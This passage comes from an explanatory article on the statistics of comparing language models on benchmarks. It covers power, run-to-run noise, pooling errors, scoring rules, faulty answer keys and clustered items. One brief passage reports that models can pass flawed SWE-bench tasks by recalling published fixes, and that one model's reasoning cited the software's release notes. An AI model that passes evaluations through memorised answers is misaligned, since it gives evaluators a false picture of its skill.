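| MRPC (paraphrases) | 1,725 | 1.6 points | 0.6 points |
| SST-2 (sentiment of film reviews) | 1,821 | 1.0 point | 0.6 points |
| RTE (whether one text implies another) | 3,000 | 1.2 points | 3.9 points |
| QQP (duplicate questions) | 390,965 | 0.1 points | 0.4 points |

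On the three smallest tests, the typical claimed improvement was well below what the test could detect. Most of the papers had not reported a significance test on these items, so Card and colleagues estimated power and significance for 57 claimed improvements from 14 papers, predicting each gain and each agreement rate from the other comparisons. By their estimates, only 46% would have had adequate power, and about 51% would have been significant. They suggested expanding or retiring MRPC and SST-2.

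They also worked through a case that matches the invented 30–20 example: 500 items, a true gap of 2 points and agreement on 90% of items. Their simulation gave a power of about 25%, compared with 29% from the formula above. A conservative version of McNemar's test would account for the difference. With 2,000 items, power rose to nearly 80%. Either a 4-point gap or agreement on 97.5% of items would have made 500 items enough, which fits the formula's result of about 483 items in both cases.

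Low power also exaggerates the gaps that reach significance. On 500 items, a true 2-point gap is significant only when the sample of items happens to exaggerate it, so the significant gaps in the simulation averaged 1.9 times the true one, or nearly 4 points. With 2,000 items, they averaged only 1.1 times the true gap.

A researcher can estimate the disagreement rate in advance from a validation set, a separate batch of similar items used during development. Card and colleagues checked this on 144 models submitted to the leaderboard of SQuAD 2.0, a reading-comprehension test. Across pairs of models, the agreement rate on the validation items had a correlation of 0.99 with the agreement rate on the test items. They then compared each submission with the best model before it. Judging by the validation results, 19 of the 143 submissions beat that model by enough to give the comparison on the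 test items 80% power. Of those 19, 14 were significantly better on the test items, compared with three of the other 124.

### Power calculated from the observed gap

All of these calculations need a value for the true gap. When a result is not significant, researchers often use the gap that the benchmark has just shown. For the invented 30–20 split, this gives a power of 29%, which can mislead them into concluding that the test was too weak and the lead may well be real.

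Hoenig and Heisey (2001), in *The Abuse of Power*, call this approach "fundamentally flawed". The observed gap divided by its standard error, z, determines the p-value. It also determines the observed power, which is very nearly the probability that a standard normal variable falls below z − 1.96. Each p-value therefore has exactly one observed power:

| Invented example: only A – only B | p-value, McNemar's statistic | Power at the observed gap |
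|---|---|---|
| 10–0 | 0.002 | 89% |
| 18–8 | 0.0499 | 50% |
| 30–20 | 0.16 | 29% |
| 60–50 | 0.34 | 16% |

A result at the 5% threshold always has an observed power of 50%, and every result that falls short of significance has less. University of Virginia Library's *Post Hoc Power Calculations Are Not Useful* explains that a high p-value always comes with low observed power, so the low power can't explain why the result was not significant. Because higher observed power means a smaller p-value, someone who takes a nonsignificant result with fairly high observed power as support for equal models is treating a smaller p-value as better evidence of equality.

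Replication Index's *The Abuse of Hoenig and Heisey* (2016) accepts that observed power is usually uninformative about a single test, but objects that people cite Hoenig and Heisey's paper for more than it shows. Card and colleagues avoided the problem when they estimated power for 57 claims, because they predicted each gain from other comparisons.

Kotawala's main measure does use the observed gap. It is the ratio N/N*, the number of items in the benchmark divided by the number needed to detect a gap of that size. For Gemma and Llama on HellaSwag, it is about one half. Kotawala responds to the objection by saying that the ratio describes the benchmark and isn't meant to show whether a particular ranking is true. But he also concedes that, for a single pair of models, the ratio adds no information to the p-value. The ratio equals z²/7.85, so it reaches 1 when z is 2.80, or p is about 0.005.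 Calling an observed gap "resolved" is therefore the same as applying a stricter significance threshold than the usual 0.05.

The ratio still has some value for readers who find "this benchmark has half the items it needs" easier to understand than a p-value, and Kotawala finds it convenient for summarising whole leaderboards. But it becomes erratic when the observed gap is close to zero. On Winogrande, a 121–120 split gives a required size of 2.4 million items, and one more win for the leader would cut it to about a quarter of that.

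Choosing the gap before the test avoids these difficulties. If a buyer would switch models only for a gain of 4 points, 500 items give 81% power to detect that gain at a 10% disagreement rate, whatever lead the benchmark later shows.

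## What if the models would answer differently on a second run?

Some of the disagreements between two models come from luck, because a language model can solve an item on one run and fail it on the next. Kübler and colleagues ran Llama 3.1 8B twice on 25,282 items with identical settings. It solved 163 items only on the first run and 168 only on the second. Lee (2026), in *Most of the LLM Routing Gap Is Task Type*, ran 14 newer models, including Claude Opus 5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, twice on 294 questions. Of the 4,116 model-question pairs, 221 (5.37%) changed between right and wrong.

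Both studies set the temperature to zero. Temperature controls how random the choice of each word is, and at zero the model should always pick the most likely word. But computers round numbers, so the result of a long sum depends slightly on the order of the additions. That order can change with the hardware, the software and the other requests a server is handling. When two words are almost equally likely, a rounding difference can change which one the model picks, and every later word depends on that choice.

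Such differences can grow larger in long answers. In the rerun by Kübler and colleagues, 328 of the 331 changed results were on MATH, a set of 5,000 competition problems. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus, 2026) follows two runs of one AI agent on the same software bug at temperature zero. The runs were identical for 93 tokens (words or pieces of words) and then differed in a phrase. In one run, the agent then searched a single file and put its fix in the wrong place, while in the other it searched the whole directory and solved the task. When agents attempted 500 such tasks ten times under the same settings, the gap between an agent's lowest and highest score was 2.2 to 6.0 points, depending on the agent and its settings.

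### Two kinds of noise and two questions

Item-sampling noise is the luck of the draw of items, described earlier, and run-to-run noise is the luck of a model's answers on one run. The law of total variance says that the two add up. For the difference between A's and B's results on an item,

total variance = variance across items of the average difference + average across items of the variance between runs.

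The invented example of 500 items shows how this works. Suppose that the two models have these chances of solving each item:

| Invented example: items | A's chance | B's chance |
|---|---|---|
| 340 | 100% | 100% |
| 70 | 0% | 0% |
| 80 | 50% | 50% |
| 10 | 100% | 0% |

On average, A scores 78% and B 76%, and their disagreements split 30–20. But 40 of the 50 disagreements come from the 80 toss-up items, where neither model is better. The run-to-run variance is 80/500 × 0.5 = 0.08, because each model contributes a variance of 0.25 on a toss-up item. The item-sampling variance is 10/500 − 0.02² = 0.0196. Their sum, 0.0996, is the per-item variance that gives the 30–20 split its standard error of 1.41 points.

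Averaging K runs per item divides only the run-to-run part by K, so the standard error of the gap becomes

SE = √( (item-sampling variance + run-to-run variance/K) / N ).

This is the right standard error for testing whether A is better on items of this kind. The standard error for testing whether A is better on these exact items leaves out the item-sampling variance, because the items are no longer treated as a sample from a larger population.

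| Invented example: runs per item | Standard error, items of this kind | Standard error, these exact items |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.41 points | 1.26 points |
| 5 | 0.84 points | 0.57 points |
| 20 | 0.69 points | 0.28 points |
| Unlimited | 0.63 points | 0 |

With five runs, A's expected lead of 2 points would be significant on either question. Even with unlimited runs, the noise for new items would not fall below 0.63 points, the same as for the 10–0 split. So by the 80% power rule, no number of runs would be enough to reliably detect a gap below about 1.8 points on this benchmark.

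McNemar's test on a single run is still valid for judging which model is better on items of this kind. Random variation between runs already affects b and c, so the p-value accounts for it as well as for the choice of items. A single run has less power than several.

Some published estimates of how many runs are needed account only for variation between runs. Bjarnason and colleagues calculate that detecting a 2-point improvement takes about 9 runs per agent and a 1-point improvement about 36, based on a standard deviation of 1.5 points between runs. That many runs is enough to rank two agents on the benchmark's 500 tasks, but the ranking might not hold on 500 other tasks.

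The extreme case is a benchmark with one item. In *Identical Runs, Different Results*, Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka (2026) gave AI agents a program that predicts flight delays and asked them to improve it. They ran six pairings of agent and model 52 times each and scored the results by AUC, the chance that the program ranks a late flight above an on-time one. The typical standard deviation between identical runs was 0.0107, larger than the 0.0095 gap between the average scores of the best and worst pairings. When two pairings were compared on three runs each, the weaker one came out ahead 28% to 44% of the time. They estimated that telling the agents apart would take about 39 to 113 runs of each, and the result would still apply only to this task.

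### What compressed models show about disagreements

Kübler and colleagues also compared Llama 3.1 8B with altered copies of itself. A negative lead in this table means the altered copy scored higher, and the p-values come from one-sided tests for a loss of accuracy.

| Change to Llama 3.1 8B | Only the original solves | Only the altered copy solves | Disagreement rate | Original's lead | p-value |
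|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (identical rerun) | 163 | 168 | 1.31% | −0.02 points | 0.63 |
| Different type of chip | 327 | 363 | 2.73% | −0.14 points | 0.92 |
| FP8 weights (8-bit numbers) | 1,095 | 1,106 | 8.71% | −0.04 points | 0.60 |
| FP8 key-value cache | 1,241 | 1,042 | 9.03% | 0.79 points | 0.00002 |
| 4-bit weights | 1,816 | 1,378 | 12.63% | 1.73 points | 5 × 10⁻¹⁵ |

Compressing the key-value cache, the store of intermediate results, produced 2,283 disagreements, and compressing the weights to FP8 produced 2,201. The disagreements split almost evenly for the compressed weights, but with the compressed cache the original model won 199 more than it lost, which is very strong evidence that compressing the cache made the model worse.

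Only the direction of the disagreements, not their number, therefore indicates which model is better. Kübler and colleagues use this result to argue against a rule, taken from a 2024 paper by Dutta and colleagues, that treats a disagreement rate of 5% or more as a sign of damage. The rule would have flagged both copies but missed the loss in Llama 3.3 70B, described earlier, where the disagreement rate was only 4.18%.

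The even split for FP8 weights does not prove that they are harmless. The 95% interval for the loss runs from −0.41 to 0.32 points, so a loss of 0.3 points is still possible.

Rerunning each model once is a simple way to separate run-to-run noise from item-sampling noise. If a model solves an item with probability u, two runs give different results with probability 2u(1 − u), which is twice the variance of one run. The run-to-run variance of the gap between two models is therefore the average of their flip rates, where a model's flip rate is the share of items on which its result changes between runs. In the invented example, both models flip on 8% of items, so run-to-run noise accounts for about 8 of the 10 percentage points of disagreement and item-sampling noise for about 2.

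The original Llama flipped between runs on only 1.31% of items. If the copy with the compressed cache is about as stable, run-to-run noise explains little of their 9.03% disagreement rate. The two versions would then differ on mostly the same items every time, so repeating the test at temperature zero would hardly make it more precise.

### When repeated runs pay off

Repeated runs can help much more at more natural temperatures. Across the more than 100,000 model pairs described earlier, Wang found that run-to-run noise was usually larger than item-sampling noise in paired comparisons. On MATH500, a set of 500 mathematics problems with about 1,000 answers per problem from each model, the item-sampling standard error was typically less than half the run-to-run standard error.

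The gain is large on small benchmarks. Wang works it out for HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, and two typical models that each solve about half of them:

| Analysis of HumanEval | Gap needed for p below 0.05 |
|---|---|
| Unpaired, one answer per problem | 11 points |
| Unpaired, averaged over many answers | 8 points |
| Paired, one answer per problem | 8 points |
| Paired, averaged over many answers | 2 to 4 points |

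Another example compares two training runs that started from the same model. With one answer per task on SWE-bench Verified, the difference between them had a z-score (the gap divided by its standard error) of 1.7. Averaging each task's results over five consecutive checkpoints, the versions of a model saved during training, raised the z-score to 3.5. A gain of this size is plausible. Wang estimates that the standard error from sampling items was about a sixth of the standard error from run-to-run variation, and at that ratio five runs should multiply the z-score by about 2.1. But checkpoints are slightly different models, so the higher z-score is evidence about a stretch of training, not about one finished model.

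Bjarnason's results agree with Wang's theory of run-to-run noise. In one of Bjarnason's set-ups, DeepSWE-preview, a model trained for software work, scored 34.4% with a standard deviation of 1.5 points between runs. Wang's theory predicts the same standard deviation for an agent that solves 34.4% of 500 tasks.

In *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?*, Zhou, Wen and colleagues (2026) seem to contradict this. They ran 16 models five times each on 99 recent programming problems and found that unlimited repetition would narrow a model's confidence interval by at most 23%, and the median model's by 14%. On average, 80% of problems had the same result in all five runs.

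The two findings are compatible, because Zhou and colleagues measured the noise in one model's score, while Wang measured the noise in the gap between two models' scores. Comparing the models on the same items cancels most of the variation in item difficulty, but not the run-to-run noise. In the invented example, unlimited runs would narrow the interval around A's own score by 12% and the interval around the gap by 56%. Temperature probably contributes to the difference between the findings too. Zhou and colleagues used 0.3 and warn that their limit may not hold at higher settings.

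New items are better than repeated runs if they cost nothing extra. In the invented example, 2,500 answers from each model give a standard error of 0.84 points if they are five runs on 500 items, and 0.63 points if they are single runs on 2,500 items. But good items are expensive to write and check. Zhou and colleagues derive the best number of runs per item as

√( (run-to-run variance / item-sampling variance) × (cost of an item / cost of an answer) ).

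With their typical values for one model, repeated runs are worthwhile when a new item costs more than about 3.5 answers. To compare two models, the formula must use the variances of the gap between them and the cost of a pair of answers. If a new item costs as much as nine pairs of answers, the formula gives about six runs per item for the invented example.

Researchers can also remove some run-to-run noise when comparing two ways of choosing words from the same model. Khanbayov and Kurban (2026), in *Truncation Samplers Are Nested*, study rules that discard unlikely next words before the model picks one. They feed both rules the same random draws, so the two texts stay identical until a draw falls on a word that only one rule allows. This reduced the variance of the comparison by a factor of 1.2 to 3.8 relative to pairing the results by question alone.

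Even so, they estimate that detecting a one-point gap would take 8 to 32 answers per question on three common benchmarks and about 210 on AIME 2025, a small set of competition mathematics problems. These figures depend on an uncertain estimate of the item-sampling noise. If that noise is at the upper end of its confidence interval, no number of answers per question would be enough on AIME.

### What temperature does to the balance

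Lowering the temperature makes a model more consistent, but it may not make comparisons between models more precise. In Wang's results on CRUXEval, a test of reasoning about short programs, the total noise in the gap between models was about the same at temperatures of 0.8 and 0.2. Most of it was run-to-run noise at 0.8 and item-sampling noise at 0.2.

Suppose that, in the invented example, a lower temperature makes each model give the same result on every run for each of the 80 toss-up items, right on half of them and wrong on the rest, independently of the other model. Each model still solves about 20 of these items that the other misses, so the overall split is still about 30–20. But every run now repeats the same split, so averaging runs doesn't change it.

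Temperature can also change a model's accuracy. Bjarnason and colleagues found that DeepSWE-preview, in a minimal set-up, solved 31.4% of tasks at a temperature of 1.0 and 20.4% at zero. Mistral's coding model Devstral 2 scored almost the same at both temperatures tested, with 63.5% at 0.2 and 63.8% at zero. Neither agent became deterministic at zero. A researcher who lowers the temperature to reduce noise may therefore rank models under settings that nobody uses.

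### How to analyse several runs per item

With K runs per item, the item is still the unit of analysis. Each item's difference is the share of runs in which A solved it minus the share in which B did. If A solves an item in four of five runs and B in two, the difference is 0.4. The average of the N differences is the accuracy gap, and their standard deviation divided by √N is the gap's standard error. The permutation test and the paired bootstrap work as they do for other graded scores, as long as each flip or draw keeps all the runs of an item together.

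For a conclusion about these exact items, only the variation within each item counts. If A solves item i in a share uᵢ of its runs and B in a share vᵢ, the standard error of the gap is

√( Σ [uᵢ(1 − uᵢ) + vᵢ(1 − vᵢ)] / (K − 1) ) / N.

Estimating the noise between runs item by item takes at least two runs. Many researchers instead compute an overall score for each run and take the standard deviation of those scores, which is a far less reliable estimate of the same noise. Wang simulated 100 items with five runs each and found that the estimate from overall scores had about 500 times the variance of the item-by-item estimate.

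The variance between items includes run-to-run noise that averaging has not removed, so the researcher must subtract that noise to estimate the item-sampling variance. In Wang's test with five runs, skipping this correction produced errors of about 70% in the estimate, even with 2,000 items.

**Pooling all K × N results from K runs on N items is wrong.** Suppose two models each give the same answers on every run and disagree 18–8 on 500 items, with an exact p-value of 0.076. Running both ten times and pooling the results turns the split into 180–80, and the p-value falls below one in a billion. The extra runs add no information, because each one repeats the same 26 disagreements. McNemar's test assumes the disagreements are independent, and repeated results on one item are not.

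In the 30–20 example, where most of the noise is between runs, the error from pooling is smaller but still matters. For a lead of 2 points, pooling five runs gives a standard error of 0.63 points and a p-value of about 0.002, when the correct values are 0.84 points and about 0.02. With 20 runs, the pooled standard error is 0.32 points and the correct one is 0.69.

*GYROval* (2026), a benchmark of cultural values in language models, links this mistake to Kish's design effect, a correction from survey statistics. Pooling understates the variance by a factor of 1 + (K − 1)ρ, where K is the number of runs per item and ρ is the share of the total variance that comes from differences between items. In the invented example, ρ is 0.20 for the gap, so the interval for five runs should be 1.34 times as wide as the pooled one. For a single model's score, Zhou and colleagues found a median ρ of 0.74,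 and the pooled interval for five runs was only about half as wide as it should have been for generalizing to new problems. For the fixed set of 99 problems, the pooled interval was about twice as wide as necessary, because pooling counts the stable differences between problems as noise.

### Majority votes and best attempts measure something else

Another common way to combine runs is to take the majority answer on each item. This measures a model's accuracy when its user asks several times and takes a vote, rather than its accuracy on one attempt. Wang gives the example of a model A that solves every item 60% of the time and a model B that solves every item 90% of the time. B leads by 30 points on single attempts. With five votes per item on true-or-false questions, A would score 68% and B 99%, and with enough votes both would score 100%.

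Other rules count an item as solved if any attempt succeeds, or only if all of them do. Bjarnason and colleagues calculated both for five attempts, for agents that used different supporting software:

| An item counts as solved if | DeepSWE-preview | Devstral 2 | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| One attempt succeeds (average accuracy) | 34.4% | 63.5% | 29.1 points |
| At least one of five attempts succeeds | 52.9% | 76.2% | 23.3 points |
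| All five attempts succeed | 15.5% | 49.1% | 33.6 points |

The choice of rule can reverse a ranking. In another of Wang's examples, B solves half of the items every time and the rest never, while A solves every item 10% of the time. B's average accuracy is 50% and A's is 10%. But if a program can check the answers, as with formal proofs, A will solve every item with enough retries, while B will never solve more than half. Averaging is right for a user who will ask once, and the other rules suit users who can retry or who need consistency.

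In the flight-delay study, three attempts were too few to rank the pairings, but choosing the best of three that followed the task's rules raised the median AUC by 0.0081 over a single attempt. Repeated runs can therefore give a team a better program without showing which agent is better.

### Which items really changed?

Developers who update a model often want to know which items it has started or stopped solving. Comparing one run of each version is unreliable because some of the changes are run-to-run noise. Cacioli borrows the Reliable Change Index from clinical psychology, where researchers use it to judge whether a patient has improved by more than measurement error. For each item, the index is the change in the share of ten runs that solved it, divided by the estimated standard error of that change. A value above 1.96 or below −1.96 counts as a reliable change.

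Cacioli compared these results with single runs at temperature zero for Llama 3 and Llama 3.1 on 1,997 items. The single runs missed 179 of the 425 items that had reliably changed (42%). Of the 329 items they flagged as changed, 83 (25%) had not reliably changed. The abstract describes the 25% as the share of all unchanged items that were wrongly flagged, but that share is about 5%. Temperature may explain part of the mismatch between the single runs and the ten runs, since the ten runs used 0.7.

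The index is more lenient than its name suggests. It uses the same standard error for every item, although results vary far more on an item that a model solves half the time than on one it nearly always solves. For the Llama pair, the threshold was a change of 0.167, so a difference of two successes in ten runs was enough. If both versions solve an item exactly half the time, chance alone produces a difference that large in about 50% of cases. An exact test on a single item would require about ten successes against five (p = 0.03).

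Many of the changes were much larger than the threshold. The median change among the flagged items was 0.5 for the Llama pair and 0.9 for the Qwen pair, so the finding that updates both gain and lose items is sound. The counts are less certain, because the 254 losses in the Qwen pair were within the range Cacioli got by shuffling the version labels. Cacioli recommends at least three runs per item, but three runs can't show that any particular item has changed. Even if one version is right all three times and the other is wrong all three times, the two-sided exact p-value is 0.10.

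### How to read a flip rate

Flips are rarely spread evenly over models or items. In Lee's study, Gemini 3.7 Flash changed none of its 294 results and DeepSeek V4 Flash changed 32. Coding questions accounted for 73 of the 221 flips and mathematics questions for one. In *ContractBench* (2026), a benchmark for AI agents, 86.6% of model-task combinations had the same outcome on every run, and eight tasks accounted for most of the variation. This is why pruning stable items, as described earlier, can save money.

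Scores move by much less than the 5.37% flip rate because flips in opposite directions cancel. Of the 221 flips, 115 went from right to wrong and 106 from wrong to right. Lee nevertheless treats a difference in accuracy as unresolved unless it exceeds both the flip rate and a second benchmark of 3.06%, while acknowledging that the flip rate counts a different event on a different denominator. If two models each flip on 5.37% of 294 items, the standard error of the gap between their scores is √(0.0537/294), or 1.35 points. A gap of about 2.7 points on a single run, half of what Lee's rule requires, would then be significant for these exact questions. For new questions of the same kind, Wang's rule of thumb gives a threshold of about 4 points at 85% accuracy, which is closer to Lee's.

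Lee also cautions that the rate comes from only two runs, and that a temporary service problem during one of them would look the same as ordinary randomness. Lee acknowledges choosing the comparison rule after seeing the results.

Small leads in the study were unstable. Claude Opus 5 and Claude Fable 5 tied for first on the first run with 249 correct answers each. On the second run, Opus 5 scored 252 and the next-best models scored 244. When Lee counted only the questions that a model solved on both runs, Opus 5 led Gemini 3.7 Flash by 245 to 244. That rule favours Gemini 3.7 Flash, which lost nothing under it because its results were the same on both runs.

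## What if the disputed items are mislabelled or belong together?

The statistical tests and intervals so far assume that the benchmark marks every item correctly and that the disagreements are independent. A wrong answer key or a broken test can violate the first assumption, and groups of related items can violate the second.

### Why faulty items gather among the disagreements

When an item's answer key is wrong, a model that answers correctly is marked wrong, and a model that makes the same mistake as the key's author is marked right. Two strong models solve nearly all the correctly labelled items, so they rarely disagree on those. They disagree much more often on mislabelled items, because one may repeat the author's mistake while the other does not.

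Suppose that an invented benchmark has 1,000 items, 30 of them with wrong keys, and that models A and B both score 96.8%:

| Invented example | Only A scores | Only B scores | Both score | Neither scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 970 sound items | 10 | 4 | 953 | 3 |
| 30 items with wrong keys | 3 | 9 | 2 | 16 |
| All 1,000 items | 13 | 13 | 955 | 19 |

The faulty items make up 3% of the benchmark but 12 of the 26 disagreements. The 13–13 split suggests the models are equal, but A leads 10–4 on the sound items. If the model marked wrong on each of the 12 faulty items actually gave the correct answer, correcting the keys changes A's score on them from 3–9 to 9–3. A then leads 19–7 overall, with an exact p-value of 0.029.

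Wrong answer keys do less harm when the models are weaker. In the 500-item example, with scores of 78% and 76%, the same proportion of wrong keys would affect 15 items. Even if the models disagreed on 40% of those items, as here, they would account for only 6 of the 50 disagreements.

Label errors do not always penalise the better model. *BigO(Bench)* (2025), a benchmark of code efficiency, describes earlier work in which larger models learned systematic label errors from their training data and reproduced them. A test set with the same errors marks those mistakes as correct.

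### How common faulty items are

The results of many models can point to suspicious items cheaply. In 2024 *Eval-Arena*, a forerunner of Wang's study of noise, listed the share of items that no model solved and the share that better models tended to do worse on:

| Benchmark | Items | No model solves | Better models do worse |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 1,319 | 2.1% | 0.5% |
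| HumanEval (programming) | 164 | 3.7% | 1.2% |
| MMLU (57 academic subjects) | 14,042 | 0.6% | 12.4% |
| ARC-Challenge (school science) | 1,165 | 14.2% | 11.2% |
| SIQA (social situations) | 1,954 | 14.5% | 19.0% |

Neither share is an error rate, because an item that no model solves may just be hard, and an item unrelated to ability will favour weaker models by chance about half the time. *BigO(Bench)* reports that 14 experts checked 5,700 MMLU questions and found errors in 6.49%, about half the share that *Eval-Arena* flagged. The error rate reached 57% in virology.

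Errors in a benchmark matter most when models have nearly solved it. *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?* (2025) cleaned a set of such benchmarks and found that, on most of them, more than half of the models' apparent errors came from wrong labels or bad questions. The share ranged from 0% to 93% across the benchmarks.

OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports an audit of the 138 tasks, out of the benchmark's 500, that OpenAI's o3 model did not solve consistently in 64 runs. At least six engineers reviewed each task, and they found serious flaws in about 82 of them (59.4%). The most common flaw was a test that required details the task never mentioned. For example, one test imports a function called get_annotation, so a correct fix that gives the function another name fails. Other tests check for features that the task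 description leaves out.

A model that solved every other task and none of those 82 would score 83.6%. The best score at the time was 80.9%, which left little room for genuine progress. Models can also pass a flawed task by remembering the published fix, so a win on such a task is poor evidence of skill. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible, and in one of them its reasoning referred to the release notes of the software it was repairing.

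OpenAI then recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro, but later withdrew the recommendation. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports that AI agents and a researcher judged 200 of the 731 public tasks broken, while engineers in a separate review judged 249 broken. OpenAI estimates that about 30% of the tasks are broken overall. Since frontier models had passed 80.3% of the tasks, at least 10 points of that score must have come from broken ones. Some of the broken tasks have tests that check too little, so an incomplete fix can pass.

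### Whether corrections change the order of models

The largest change in rankings was on BIRD, a benchmark in which AI agents turn questions into database queries. Jin, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Pervasive Annotation Errors Break Text-to-SQL Benchmarks and Leaderboards*, drew 100 of its 1,534 development items at random, corrected the 48 that had errors, and ran 16 agents on both versions. An agent called CHESS rose from 62% to 81%, and from seventh place to a tie for first. The agents previously ranked first and second fell to seventh and eleventh. The rank correlation between the two orders, which is 1 for identical orders, was 0.32.

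Some of that movement is noise. With 100 items and scores near 65%, Wang's rule of thumb requires a gap of more than 9 points for significance. The agents also had to answer again because the corrections changed many of the questions. But the small sample can't explain most of the change in ranking, because the uncorrected sample ranked the agents much as the full set did, with a correlation of 0.85. A 19-point gain is also far larger than the noise.

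On other benchmarks, correcting errors changed scores more than ranks. *Hard or Mislabeled?* (2026) studied image benchmarks built from pictures that earlier models had failed, a selection method that also collects label errors. Correcting the labels in a sample from one of them, ImageNet-Hard, reversed the order of about 5% of model pairs (Kendall's tau of 0.90 between the two rankings). *KnowVis* (2026) corrected an AI judge's errors on 50 images from five image generators, and no generator moved more than one place. Ranks shifted more in *RePOPE* (2025), a relabelled test of whether models can tell which objects are in a picture, where two versions of InternVL2.5 dropped to the bottom.

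*BigO(Bench)* cites HumanEval as a reassuring case because stricter tests cut pass rates by as much as 28.9% but barely changed the order of the models. The few reversals were between models that had nearly tied, so this is little help to a buyer choosing between two closely matched models.

### Reviewing the disputed items

When a close comparison matters, the researcher can have people check the disputed items. Reviewers should see each question with both models' answers and the official answer in random order, without knowing which is which, and decide which answers are acceptable. Otherwise, a company comparing its own model with a rival's could easily notice the answer-key errors that lowered its own model's score and overlook the others.

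OpenAI's review of SWE-Bench Pro was partly blind. Five engineers judged each task from its description, tests and reference solution before they saw any model's attempt. However, they reviewed only tasks that an automated filter had flagged, so their results don't establish how often they would have called an ordinary task broken. OpenAI could have measured this by mixing in some unflagged tasks.

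**Reviewing only a model's failures inflates its score**, because wrong answer keys also give credit for wrong answers. On BIRD, corrections turned an average of 16.4 items per agent from wrong to right and 8.0 from right to wrong. Reviewing only failures would have missed the second group and roughly doubled the average gain. In one comparison in *Hard or Mislabeled?*, 26% of a model's original errors became successes and 13% of its original successes became errors, so its score rose only from 64.3% to 65.3%.

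Reviewing only the disagreements treats both models alike, but it still misses some evidence. Two models can both fail an item with different answers, and if the key is wrong, one of those answers may be correct. Suppose that, of the 16 faulty items in the invented example that neither model scored on, both gave the correct answer on 12, only A did on 3 and only B did on 1. The split is then:

| Invented example | Split | Exact p-value |
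|---|---|---|
| Original keys | 13–13 | 1 |
| Keys corrected on the disagreements only | 19–7 | 0.029 |
| Keys corrected on all items | 22–8 | 0.016 |
| The 30 faulty items dropped | 10–4 | 0.18 |

It is safest to review every item on which the models gave different answers, whether or not their marks differ. In this example that is at most 33 items out of 1,000. Programming tasks need more work, because two different programs can both pass a weak test even if only one is right.

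The last row shows the effect of dropping faulty items instead of correcting them. Dropping them discards real evidence about which model is better, and if the search for faults covered only one model's failures, it also brings back the selection bias described earlier. For example, removing only the 82 flawed tasks from SWE-bench Verified would help o3, because the audit looked only at tasks that o3 had trouble with. Ganhotra (2026) argues in *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards* that leaderboards should publish their audit results and a second score on any cleaner subset. Readers would also need to know how the auditors chose the items they checked.

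### When items come in groups

Even with perfect keys, 50 disagreements may be worth fewer than 50 pieces of evidence. Reading tests often ask several questions about one passage, and a model that misunderstands the passage can lose all of them at once. Statisticians call such groups clusters, and repeated runs of one item are a special case. The design effect from the previous section therefore applies here too. If the clusters have about m items each, the variance of the accuracy gap grows by a factor of

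1 + (m − 1) × ICC.

The intraclass correlation (ICC) is the share of the variation in the per-item differences between A and B that comes from differences between clusters. It is 0 if A's lead varies between clusters only by chance, and 1 if all items within each cluster give the same result.

Suppose the 500 invented items are five questions on each of 100 passages, with an ICC of 0.2. The design effect is then 1.8, so the benchmark gives about as much information as 278 independent items. The 18–8 split was on the edge of significance by McNemar's statistic, but adjusting for the design effect raises its p-value to about 0.14.

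Miller gives a formula that does not need the ICC. With d as the difference between A's and B's scores on an item, the clustered standard error of the gap is

SE = √( Σ over clusters [ Σ over items in the cluster (d − gap) ]² ) / N.

The formula adds up the deviations within each cluster before squaring, so deviations in the same direction reinforce each other. A bootstrap that draws whole passages instead of single questions serves the same purpose. On DROP, which has 9,622 questions about 588 passages, Miller found that the standard error of a single model's score was 1.34 points with the clustering correction and 0.44 without it, as if the benchmark had about a ninth as many questions. On RACE-H, another reading test, the correction raised the standard error by only 10%. Pairing cancels some of this effect, so a researcher comparing models should apply the formula to the differences between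 them, not to each model's score.

### Subjects as clusters on MMLU-Pro

Kotawala applied the design effect to the top ten models on MMLU-Pro, treating its 14 subjects as clusters of about 859 questions each. This raised the number of unresolved gaps between models ranked next to each other from four of nine to six. With clusters this large, even a tiny intraclass correlation matters.

| Ranks compared | Gap | ICC | Design effect | Items needed, ignoring clusters | Items needed, subjects as clusters |
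|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 and 3 | 1.73 points | 0 | 1.0 | 778 | 778 |
| 4 and 5 | 6.61 points | 0.036 | 31.5 | 432 | 13,621 |
| 5 and 6 | 1.88 points | 0.007 | 6.7 | 5,786 | 39,009 |

Detecting the 6.61-point gap between ranks 4 and 5 seemed to require only 432 items, but after accounting for clustering it requires more than the 12,032 in MMLU-Pro. Adding questions in the same 14 subjects would not make up the shortfall. The calculation assumes clusters of constant size, so a requirement of 13,621 items means about 16 subjects, and 39,009 items means about 45.

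The clustered results are still compatible with a real lead at rank 4. The required number of items is only slightly above the benchmark's size, and when Kotawala resampled the 14 subjects, the gap was unresolved in only 55% of the resamples. A gap of that size is still significant, with a p-value of about 0.009 by the normal approximation. Clustering weakens the lead of rank 5 over rank 6 more, raising its p-value from 0.00005 to about 0.12.

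The number of unresolved gaps depends on how the researcher defines a cluster:

| Definition of a cluster | Clusters | Unresolved gaps, out of nine |
|---|---|---|
| Random groups of items | 14 | 4 |
| Each subject split in half | 28 | 5 |
| Subjects | 14 | 6 |
| Items grouped by difficulty | 4 | 9 |

Random groups had no effect, as expected. Splitting a subject in half probably understates the clustering, because the halves are still related. The figure of nine deserves little weight because Kotawala defined difficulty by how often the same ten models solved each item. Models can hardly differ on items that nearly all of them solve or fail, so this grouping produces large differences between clusters by construction. Subjects are the most natural grouping, and leaving out any one of them still gave a count of five or six.

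### Better overall or better at most subjects

A large design effect across subjects means that the lead is uneven. In the 30–20 example, suppose that the 500 items cover five subjects with 100 items each:

| Invented example: subject | Only A solves | Only B solves | A's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 18 | 2 | 16 points |
| Physics | 3 | 4 | −1 point |
| Biology | 3 | 5 | −2 points |
| Law | 3 | 4 | −1 point |
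| History | 3 | 5 | −2 points |

A leads by 2 points overall but trails in four of the five subjects. A is the better choice for a mathematics assistant. Across the other four subjects combined, B wins 18 disputed items to A's 12, a lead that could easily be due to chance (p = 0.36). The standard error of A's overall lead is 1.41 points if only these five subjects matter, but 3.5 points if they are treated as a sample of all the subjects a user might ask about.

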